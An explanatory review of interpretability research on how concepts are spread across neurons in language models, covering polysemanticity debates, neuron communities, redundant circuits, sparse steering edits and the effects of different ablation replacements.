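Two concepts can look well separated on a plot, with only a third of their area in common, yet an edit aimed at concept A will still affect concept B more than two times out of three.

### What range editing saved

Haider and colleagues tested the method by trying to make a model fail on one class while still recognising the others. They zeroed the salient coordinates either everywhere (full masking) or only inside the target class's range (range masking). In Llama they masked 30% of the coordinates in the penultimate layer, over 900 of them, which is a very large edit by the standards of steering.

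On AG-News, full masking and range masking both cut accuracy on the target class by about 0.93, from a perfect score. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.66 under full masking and 0.48 under range masking. The table shows the remaining accuracy on the other classes and the perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Llama's perplexity before any edit was 7.0.

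| Dataset | Other classes, before | After full masking | After range masking | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 12.2 | 7.9 |

Range masking was clearly better, but it still made the model misclassify half of the stories it was supposed to leave alone, which is too much damage for a targeted edit. The results for GPT-2 are more encouraging. Masking half the coordinates lowered accuracy on the target classes in AG-News and DBPedia-14 by around 0.8. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.06 and 0.015, respectively, under range masking, compared with about 0.15 under full masking. However, GPT-2's average confidence in the other AG-News classes fell further under range masking (0.22) than under full masking (0.16).

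Some of Llama's collateral damage seems to come from zeroing itself, since zero can be an extreme value for a coordinate that is normally far from it. Haider and colleagues tried a gentler edit that shrinks each activation inside the range according to its distance from the class mean. With this edit, the other classes lost less than 0.3, often less than 0.15, and perplexity rose by only 0.4 to 0.6.

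What does the improvement say about neurons? Less than one might think. On texts of the target class, the two kinds of masking do almost the same thing, because the range covers nearly all of that class's activations. On other texts, range masking makes some of the changes that full masking makes and skips the rest. The gain therefore measures how well the ranges recognise the target class. An edit that first ran a perfect classifier, and acted only on texts of the target class, would leave the other classes untouched however tangled the coordinates were. Range editing is a useful way to add a condition to an edit, but its success doesn't show that a neuron keeps its concepts in separate compartments. (The paper reports a similar gain for ranges within SAE features.)

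### Splitting a neuron into meanings

Other methods try to list a neuron's meanings instead of testing it against labels chosen in advance. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o read passages that strongly activate a neuron and wrote broad explanations, then split them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when a line of code begins with a comment". An embedding model turned each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar ones. *NeuronScope* counted each group as one meaning. Finally, GPT-4o rewrote one explanation per group up to five times, keeping the version that best predicted the neuron's activations on new text.

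Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings each in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages come from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so they may not hold for the many neurons that are rarely active, which might have fewer meanings.

The count also depends on how finely the system divides its descriptions, because it clusters sentences about the neuron and needs only two similar sentences to form a group. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of the Llama model, NeuronScope lists three meanings: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), names of towns with notable institutions, and names of towns in general. Most people would call that one concept at three levels of detail. The three meanings of neuron 6025 all involve fields, keywords or function parameters in code. But some of the six meanings of neuron 8893, including code with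 logical flaws and plus signs that mark added lines, are harder to put under one heading narrower than "programming".

The explanations are also far from complete. After refinement, their predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation. The rest might be due to further meanings or to poor wording of the ones already listed.

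Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid descriptions altogether at the splitting stage. Their method separates a neuron's responses by their causes inside the network. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it:

$$a = \sum_j W_j\, q_j + b$$

so the contribution of upstream unit $j$ on a given input is exactly $W_j q_j$. DUNE collects the inputs that activate the neuron most, computes all the contributions for each, and clusters inputs with similar patterns. It then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster. If an upstream unit matters mainly to one cluster, that subunit gets its whole weight, and if no cluster clearly dominates, the subunits share the weight equally.

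Take an invented neuron with weights $(2, 2, 1)$ and no bias. A picture of a dog produces upstream activations $(1, 0, 1)$ and a picture of a violin produces $(0, 1, 1)$. DUNE would build a dog subunit with weights $(2, 0, 0.5)$ and a violin subunit with weights $(0, 2, 0.5)$:

| | Dog picture | Violin picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 3 | 3 |
| Dog subunit | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0.5 | 2.5 |

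The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so splitting it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The subunits can also tell the two pictures in the example apart, because their values differ between the pictures. No range of the original neuron's values could do this, because the neuron has the same value for both.

Bağcı and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that process images. In DINOv2, splitting neurons into subunits raised the similarity score for a unit's top images from 36 to 65, while image-classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best-scoring dictionary method in their comparison reached 57, and accuracy fell to 82.9%. They also edited a captioning model, LLaVA-OneVision, to stop it from mentioning a chosen object, such as a cake. When the methods were equally successful at removing the object, switching off subunits preserved more of the rest of the caption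 than editing whole neurons or SAE features.

That is direct evidence that some side effects of neuron edits come from separable causes. But DUNE can't separate two concepts that reach a neuron through the same upstream units, and it will split a single concept that reaches the neuron through two routes. The subunits also recombine before later layers use them, so a researcher can silence the violin response and keep the dog response, but can't give the two responses different effects on those layers.

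### Neurons for absent concepts

A neuron may also respond to a concept by being active when the concept is missing. Let $z$ be the strength of science content in a news story, from 0 to 1, and suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$. It is fully active on world news, sport and business, and inactive on science. Someone looking only at its strongest activations would see three unrelated topics, although its activation depends only on science content.

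NeuronScope would probably miss this pattern because it starts from the passages that activate a neuron most. The salience ranking in NeuronLens would list the neuron under three classes and so count it as polysemantic. Plotting the activations for each class, as Haider and colleagues do, would show the pattern, with three curves near 1 and the fourth near 0.

This mistake matters for steering because zeroing the neuron on a sports story gives it exactly the value it would have on a science story. Later layers then receive a signal that science content is present, and nothing about sport is removed. A researcher trying to erase sport could end up pushing the model toward science.

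Neurons that suppress an output have a negative effect, not a negative trigger. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that suppress the word "fraction". Removing the pair raised the probability of "fractions" as the next word in one prompt from 21% to 74%.

A neuron's activation can also be negative in the MLPs of Llama 3 and similar models, because it is a product, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" only through its negative activations, so a search restricted to large positive values would miss that role.

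### One pattern in several guises

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for polysemanticity from the start. He had helped describe the neuron for cat faces and car fronts that became the standard example. He now thinks that most neurons have one main function, and that their odd-looking responses are mostly extensions of it.

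Cammarata calls the mechanism recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to new triggers related to its existing ones, then to triggers related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers seem unrelated unless you follow the steps between them. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector for a V shape that cats and cars share.

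Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the classifier that contains the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99 to 100% are when the network has newer architectural components and the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to pack unrelated concepts together, because the small versions should then do so most.

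There is less evidence for language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He says these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and are only a rough guide.

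Counting poles separately also makes neurons look more specialized than they are for steering. If a neuron has one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative, each pole has a single function, but zeroing the neuron disrupts both.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured this more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks. The team grouped each neuron's activations into modes according to which upstream components caused them and which downstream components used them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the others, but some were "genuinely polysemantic". The model's performance depended mostly on strong activations. When the team zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations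 on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

This partly explains why the new counts are so much lower than the old ones. A neuron's weak activations are numerous and varied, so including them makes the neuron look polysemantic, but ignoring them may barely hurt the model's performance. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

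Reaction to the essay was mixed. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of leading models' inner workings below 0.01%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the zeroing test on 23 open models and found a possible confound. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which controls which tokens each block receives. A neuron that receives only a narrow range of text will seem to respond to few concepts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this holds for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

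Even if Cammarata is right, a steering edit could have side effects on seemingly unrelated topics, because a neuron that one description correctly captures can still affect several topics. The "John" neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study contributes to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what it adds to the output, this neuron has a single function, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But switching it off to weaken a model's knowledge of hacking tools would also remove support for an answer about the Bible.

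### Telling the two readings apart

The disagreement is hard to settle by inspection because people easily invent themes and can also miss real ones. A commenter on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines scientists who lack the concept of entropy and find a detector for it. The detector's reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the scientists conclude that it is polysemantic.

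A blind comparison would guard against both errors. Raters would see pairs of triggers, some from one neuron and others from two different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found a common theme about as often in both kinds of pair, the "one main job" description would reflect the raters' tendency to find themes more than the neuron's behavior. If they found a theme far more often in same-neuron pairs, arbitrary packing would be much less plausible.

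The proposed theme should also predict which new inputs activate the neuron. If the famous image neuron detects a V shape, then a bare V should activate it, while cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V should not. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model descriptions of neurons. The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron or was random text, and it could write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But a description that listed two unrelated triggers could pass both tests. To support one general pattern, the description would have to predict triggers that were not used in writing it.

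The two explanations can also be tested by tracking neurons during training. If recursive generalization is right, each new trigger should resemble one the neuron already has, as "diy" resembles "iy", whereas under arbitrary packing it need not. Cammarata says that the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1 do gain triggers similar to their existing ones. Evidence from a random sample of neurons in a language model, tracked across training checkpoints, would be more convincing.

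Related triggers would be evidence against arbitrary packing, but they would not rule out superposition, because networks may also give related concepts overlapping directions. The model could still have more concepts than dimensions. Varying a language model's size while keeping its data fixed, as Cammarata did with the image classifier, would test this more directly. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure.

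## How many neurons carry one concept, and can others take their place?

The number of neurons that carry a concept depends on whether one counts the neurons that must be removed to stop an output or those that must be activated to produce it. In the earlier example of three neurons whose sum must exceed 1.5, a researcher has to remove two to stop the output. But if all three start at zero, setting one to 2 produces it.

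Which count matters depends on whether steering adds or suppresses a behaviour. Adding one resembles setting one neuron to 2, and other neurons that carry the same concept don't interfere. When steering suppresses a behaviour, it resembles removing neurons, so any carrier the researcher overlooks may still produce the behaviour.

### Finding groups without choosing a concept first

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that work together across many prompts. They didn't decide beforehand which behaviours to look for. Instead they took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each neuron on each prompt by

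$$a_j = \left|\, h_j\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation at the last token and $\hat{y}$ is the next token that the model considers most likely. The score is a rough estimate of how much the log-probability of that token would change if the neuron's activation fell to zero. As a check, the team looked for a set of neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had tied to arithmetic. The 40 top-scoring neurons in that layer included 14 of the 15 known ones for questions about weekdays, but only 17 of 28 for plain addition. The score therefore finds most of the right neurons and can miss a good number.

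Shilov and colleagues kept the five top-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. They then built a graph that links two neurons if both rank in the top five for their layers on the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm divided the graph into groups, which they call communities, at six levels of coarseness. They discarded groups of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons that ranked in the top five on over a fifth of all prompts.

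Neurons that often score highly together need not do anything together, so the team tested the communities by intervention on another ten million prompts. They measured the change in the model's prediction by the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ is the original probability of each possible next token $t$ and $q$ is its probability after the edit. The result is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one word, a divergence of 0.2 means that the word keeps 82% of the probability, and 0.7 means that it keeps half. A community explains a prompt, for some set of layers, if it passes three tests:

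- **Necessity.** Zeroing the community's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Zeroing the community as well gives at least 0.7. This guards against layers that contribute nothing to the prediction, where any group at all would pass the sufficiency test.

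### The word after "an"

One community of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested these neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", sampled without regard to whether the community mattered there. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. If a model had been certain of its next word, a divergence that large would leave that word with less than 1% of the probability. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When the team kept the six plus four always-on neurons and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

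Oddly, removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in the same layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Perhaps the other neurons push the model toward common words such as "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them.

"Sufficient" here means only that the six neurons can replace what the MLP blocks in their own layers contribute, because all the attention blocks and the MLP blocks of the other 26 layers kept running. The necessity result is more striking for steering. On most prompts, the rest of the model was intact but did not make up for the loss of the six neurons. The exceptions include stock phrases such as "to give you an", where the model can still predict "example" from the phrase itself.

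The results are quite different inside the community. On 100 prompts that the community explains, the team switched off the other MLP neurons in the community's layers (again sparing the always-on ones) and tested all $2^6 = 64$ combinations of keeping or removing each of its six neurons.

| Community neurons left on | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
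| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, as in the example of three neurons and a threshold. Yet the neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". The neurons contribute to the same outcome, and once a few have done so, the others add very little.

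The neurons also contribute unequally. The two in layers 5 and 12 do better together than the four that remain after removing those in layers 5 and 14. The number of neurons edited is therefore a poor measure of how much of a concept the edit has affected.

The six neurons lie in successive layers, but they don't form a pure relay, in which each neuron activates the next. A pure relay would fail if any neuron were missing, and this community still works when any one member is removed. The neurons may influence one another to some degree, and results from the subsets can't distinguish that influence from independent contributions.

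Other communities are much more fragile. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text, such as the filename Delta.exe in a passage about malware. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers can't know whether other neurons can take over a concept without testing that concept.

### What the communities leave out

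For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one layer could be explained by a community. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still had at least one explained layer.

To test how much of this could be chance, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and each neuron's frequency the same. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%. Both figures require only one layer, so the 3% does not estimate how many prompts would pass by chance if twelve layers were required. The communities are clearly real, but perhaps a third of the headline coverage would also appear with shuffled groups.

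Nearly 90% of prompts remain unexplained. Many predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons that each contribute a little, or the search may have missed small groups. Its prompts may have included too few examples of a behaviour, and its score may have overlooked some of the neurons. The search also considered only the last token, so it would miss a computation in which some neurons process earlier words and others use the result. Shilov and colleagues stress that their coverage isn't an upper limit.

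When a language model sorted the communities of neurons by function, 42.3% completed common phrases and 19.5% lowered the probability of a particular word. Those that promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, made up 9.0% of communities and accounted for 3.0% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. The labels are rough, but few of them resemble sycophancy, confidence or tone, the usual targets of steering. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training dedicates small groups of neurons to computations that are frequent and need a precise answer. If they are right, the rule for "an" is close to a best case, and a trait like politeness may involve many more neurons.

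The communities also can't show whether concepts share neurons, because at each level of coarseness the clustering algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one community, even if it works in several.

### Scar, Simba and 4,096 subsets

In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. When Cammarata removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. That probability was 0.91 when Cammarata instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

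The experiment shows that the group matters. But Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that the published account doesn't explain why there are 18 neurons, how Cammarata removed them, or what happens with fewer. Yavuz's follow-up produces the same kind of error in three much smaller models instead of the original, with groups of neurons small enough to test completely.

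Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Simba is the bridge. The models knew almost all the individual facts but could combine them only about half the time, and when they failed they typically answered with the bridge. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly and with a reasonable margin. The margin is

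$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Scar}) - \text{logit}(\text{Simba})$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. If an edit pushes $m$ below zero, the model prefers "Simba" and the answer has flipped.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons. Six had the largest measured effects on the margin, and the other six came next by estimated effect. To edit a neuron, Yavuz replaced its activation at the last token with its value on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba. Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

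| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The selected group was almost always larger than necessary, and a few neurons were often enough. The *Lion King* question needed at least four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For 17 of the 28 answers that flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Someone who found only one of these subsets could easily mistake it for the only one behind the answer.

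Separate sets of neurons that could each flip the answer were much more common when the model was less confident. Of the 15 flipped answers with an original margin below 4, meaning the correct token was less than about 55 times as likely as the bridge, 13 had flipping subsets that shared no neuron, compared with 4 of the 13 above that margin. Yavuz treats the link as exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, and because the more and less confident answers came from different questions.

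Arithmetic alone would produce such a link. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so the group contains four separate flipping sets. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The neurons are equally replaceable in both cases. Finding separate flipping sets may therefore mean only that the model was already close to changing its answer.

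But simple addition can't account for all of them. If the effects added up, two separate sets could each flip the answer only when the whole group moved the margin by more than twice its original size. In Llama the median shift was 1.89 times the original margin, so at most five of the 11 questions can have had a shift that large, yet seven had separate flipping sets. For at least two questions, the neurons therefore partly duplicate each other's effects, unless other members of the group push in the opposite direction. Yavuz's own fit also suggests duplication, since a subset moved the margin on average by only about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects.

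Editing the same 12 neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question but moved the margin by only 9 to 18% on questions about other subjects, which suggests the edit was well targeted. However, the margin still fell by 85 to 92% when Yavuz overwrote the neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question. Much of the shift away from "Scar" therefore comes from disturbing these neurons at all, whatever the new values represent, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the group encodes only the bridge. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, a group of neurons outperformed the random control even though its activations barely differed between questions.

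Some of the counts are less certain than they look because Yavuz identified the separate flipping sets by the margin and didn't check them by having the models write out answers. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, four different sets of four neurons did make the model write "Simba", but all four sets contained the same two neurons. Every result also concerns only the 12 neurons Yavuz selected. Neurons outside that group might flip the answer too, so the study probably undercounts the alternatives.

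### Switching on a task with a few coordinates

Both of these studies first pick neurons by their individual importance. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* describes a method, DSI, that looks for a set of units that work well together. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are coordinates of attention head outputs, not MLP neurons. Attention heads are the parallel channels that make up an attention block.

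The aim is to make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, the prompt gives the word "loved" and the edit should make the model answer in French. The search for a set of at most $n$ coordinates has four steps:

1. Measure how much each coordinate's average activation differs between prompts that contain ten worked examples of the task and prompts that contain none. Call the difference $a'_i$.
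2. Estimate how strongly the correct answer depends on each coordinate, using a version of the gradient that is less sensitive to noise. Call this $g_i$.
3. Start with the $n$ coordinates for which $g_i a'_i$ is largest, and add $a'_i$ to each.
4. With that edit in place, estimate the effects again. Adjust the strength of each coordinate and exchange some coordinates for others, then repeat for up to 50 steps.

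The final edit adds $s_i a'_i$ to coordinate $i$, where $s_i$ is the strength found by the search. This strength is zero for all but $n$ coordinates.

The repetition is needed because the effect of one edit can depend on the others. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that computes $x$, copies it, and multiplies the two copies to get $x^2$. When $x = 1$, adding 1 before the copying gives $2 \times 2 = 4$, an increase of 3. Adding 1 to just one of the copies gives $2 \times 1 = 2$, an increase of 1. Doing both gives $3 \times 2 = 6$, an increase of 5 rather than $3 + 1 = 4$. In Llama 3.2, some of the 16 coordinates with the best estimated effects on translation into French made the correct word less likely, and the best strength for one coordinate depended on the strength of another.

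Yavuz found far fewer interactions. In only 22 of about 2,100 pairs of neurons did the combined effect clearly differ from the sum of the separate effects, though noise could have hidden small differences. The two findings are compatible because Yavuz overwrote neurons with values they take on a real question, while DSI can push a coordinate well beyond its usual range, where a model is less likely to respond in proportion.

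On 12 tasks, the average accuracy of the three models without an edit ranged from 1 to 28%, depending on the model and the kind of task. Editing 64 coordinates, fewer than 0.1% of the total, raised it to between 86 and 98%. For many tasks, 4 to 32 coordinates were enough. Accuracy reached only 53 to 74% when the edit used the 64 coordinates ranked highest by the first estimate and applied the same strength to all of them.

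The model could already translate English into French when given examples, and the edit to 32 coordinates only determines which task it performs. A small set of units can therefore select an ability that depends on a great many others.

The selected coordinates may also not be special. As in the residual stream, no function acts on the outputs of an attention head one coordinate at a time, so there is little reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. If the search did equally well after a random rotation of these outputs, the small sets would show how much a well-chosen edit can achieve, but very little about where the model stores the task.

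### Do different searches find different sets?

The search runs ten times for each task from different starting points, partly to encourage exploration of different sets. Comparing the ten resulting sets would have been a good test of uniqueness, but the paper doesn't report how much they overlap. It compares only the first estimate with the refined set. These two share some coordinates and differ in many, but the first estimate performs considerably worse, so the difference doesn't show that two equally good sets exist.

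Better evidence comes from an experiment, run for another purpose, that restricted the search to a single layer a third of the way through the model. Edits to a few coordinates in that layer were much less accurate than edits spread over many layers, but edits to 64 or more were also effective. When the search could use any layer, the 64 coordinates it selected were scattered over many attention heads, mostly in middle and later layers. The two sets can therefore have little in common, yet both make the model translate into French, so a researcher who found either one could correctly report that 64 units control the task.

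The sets of coordinates selected for different concepts can also overlap. The team used DSI to make Gemma 2 9B bring a chosen concept, such as musical instruments or legal terms, into its answers to ordinary requests. In the 256-coordinate edits for 150 concepts that DSI could steer reasonably well, 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the edits, so these coordinates made up at least a quarter of each edit on average.

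The team suggests that these 81 coordinates support a general process for expressing concepts in text. But some of them may instead make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contain a concept, while Gemma wrote the examples without it. Comparing two concepts using only text from the same model would distinguish these explanations.

Beyond this common core, the overlap follows meaning to some extent. Grouping the 150 concepts by the proportion of coordinates their edits share gave 26 clusters and left 15 concepts ungrouped. One cluster contains personal struggles, loss and distress, and another contains churches, religious affiliations and political power. But a cluster of 14 concepts includes real estate, past-tense verbs, cities and sentence-ending punctuation. Unless these concepts have some link that people don't notice, overlap between edits is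 an unreliable sign that two concepts are related.

### Enough neurons, or all of them?

One successful edit can show that a few neurons are enough to change an answer, but not that they are the only ones carrying the concept behind it. That would require evidence that no other units would do, which is much harder to get. Yavuz reports that Méloux and colleagues had already shown in small networks, where they could list every candidate, that several circuits can usually explain the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models.

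Many neurons seem to carry each fact. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Yavuz's result that one to eight neurons can change an answer need not conflict with this, because Yavuz's edit supplies a rival answer, on two-step questions that small models only just manage. The edit only has to make "Simba" score higher and doesn't have to remove what the model knows about Scar.

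Redundancy can make edits meant to suppress something unreliable. If sets A and B can each flip an answer and a researcher edits only A, the edit has to outweigh the effect of the untouched neurons in B. The same edit may be too weak on questions where the model is more confident. It would then look reliable on the questions used to develop it but fail on others, even though the researcher correctly identified neurons that influence the answer.

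Of the groups described here, the six neurons for "an" come closest to being the only neurons that carry a concept, because removing all six disrupts most predictions even though the rest of the model is intact. But this evidence covers only one rule at one position in the text.

A direct test would be to repeat the search with the first set excluded, then with the first two sets excluded, and so on, until the search no longer finds an edit that works. If the second search failed, the claim that the first set was special would be much stronger. If ten searches in a row succeeded, the first set would be just one of many that work. DSI could run this test with little modification, since it already limits which coordinates an edit may use.

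## What does switching neurons off prove about them?

Switching a neuron off means replacing its output with another number, because the later layers still need an input. Shilov and colleagues used zeros to test their neuron communities, while Yavuz used the values those neurons have when the model processes a simpler question. Each replacement tests something different, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

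Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on the current input, $a'$ on some other input, and $\mu$ on average. Suppose also that each unit of activation raises the margin between the right answer and a wrong one by $w$.

| Replacement | Drop in the margin | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $wa$ | Does the answer depend on this neuron being active at all? |
| The neuron's average | $w(a-\mu)$ | Does it depend on how the neuron's value here departs from normal? |
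| Its value on another input (resampling) | $w(a-a')$ | Does it depend on how the neuron differs between these two inputs? |

If $w = 1$, $a = 2.6$, $\mu = 2.5$ and $a' = 2.4$, setting the neuron to zero causes a drop of 2.6, while setting it to $\mu$ causes a drop of 0.1 and setting it to $a'$ a drop of 0.2. Almost all of the effect of zeroing comes from a constant that the neuron contributes on every input, and the other two replacements leave that constant in place.

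*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. It also describes optimal ablation, which sets a unit to the constant that minimises the model's loss, to test how well the model could do if the unit never varied.

### A large effect without the content

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin here is between the two letters. Yavuz zeroed, one at a time, each neuron in two layers and used the results to select a group of 12.

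Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones left it unchanged. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together. The group worked in much the same way on rephrased questions, and zeroing it lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These results might suggest that the neurons store the model's information about capitals.

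But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values on other capital questions, the margin moved by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter. So the neurons don't seem to encode the correct letter either.

This is because these activations hardly vary. Their typical size was 2.53, and their typical distance from their average on the other questions was 0.12. Setting an activation to zero therefore moves it about 20 times as far as replacing it with that average. If the effect is proportional to the distance, using the average should change the margin by about $27\% \times 0.12 / 2.53 \approx 1.3\%$, which is close to what Yavuz found.

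Neurons that carry a constant signal easily pass the usual checks. Switching them off affects the answer much more than switching off random neurons, because the answer depends on the signal. The effect also transfers to new questions, because the signal is the same on every question. But a similar effect on a question about another country would count against the claim that the neurons hold "Paris".

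One neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, and still did after Yavuz swapped the options. Its signal could support A on one question and B on another, whereas a fixed push toward A would lower the margin whenever B was right. The signal probably helps later layers strengthen whichever answer the rest of the model favours, though Yavuz didn't test this.

The neurons may still carry some content. All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so they would preserve a signal that the question is multiple-choice and about geography. Using values from questions on another subject, or in another format, could test for that.

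Zeroing and resampling can also agree. For the two-step questions, Yavuz used zeroing to select a separate group of neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and giving them values from another two-step question lowered it by 1.37 times, so their values clearly matter. But zeroing them damaged the right answer more than it promoted the rival one. With the neurons zeroed, the model answered "France" instead of "Italy" when asked where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born. When Yavuz supplied values from a question whose answer was Leonardo, the model began its reply with "Leonardo da Vinci".

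### When does the replacement matter?

Many results hold regardless of what replaces a unit's output. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three replacements in Qwen2.5-32B. With all three, removing the neurons tied to a subject area hurt performance in that area more than in the others.

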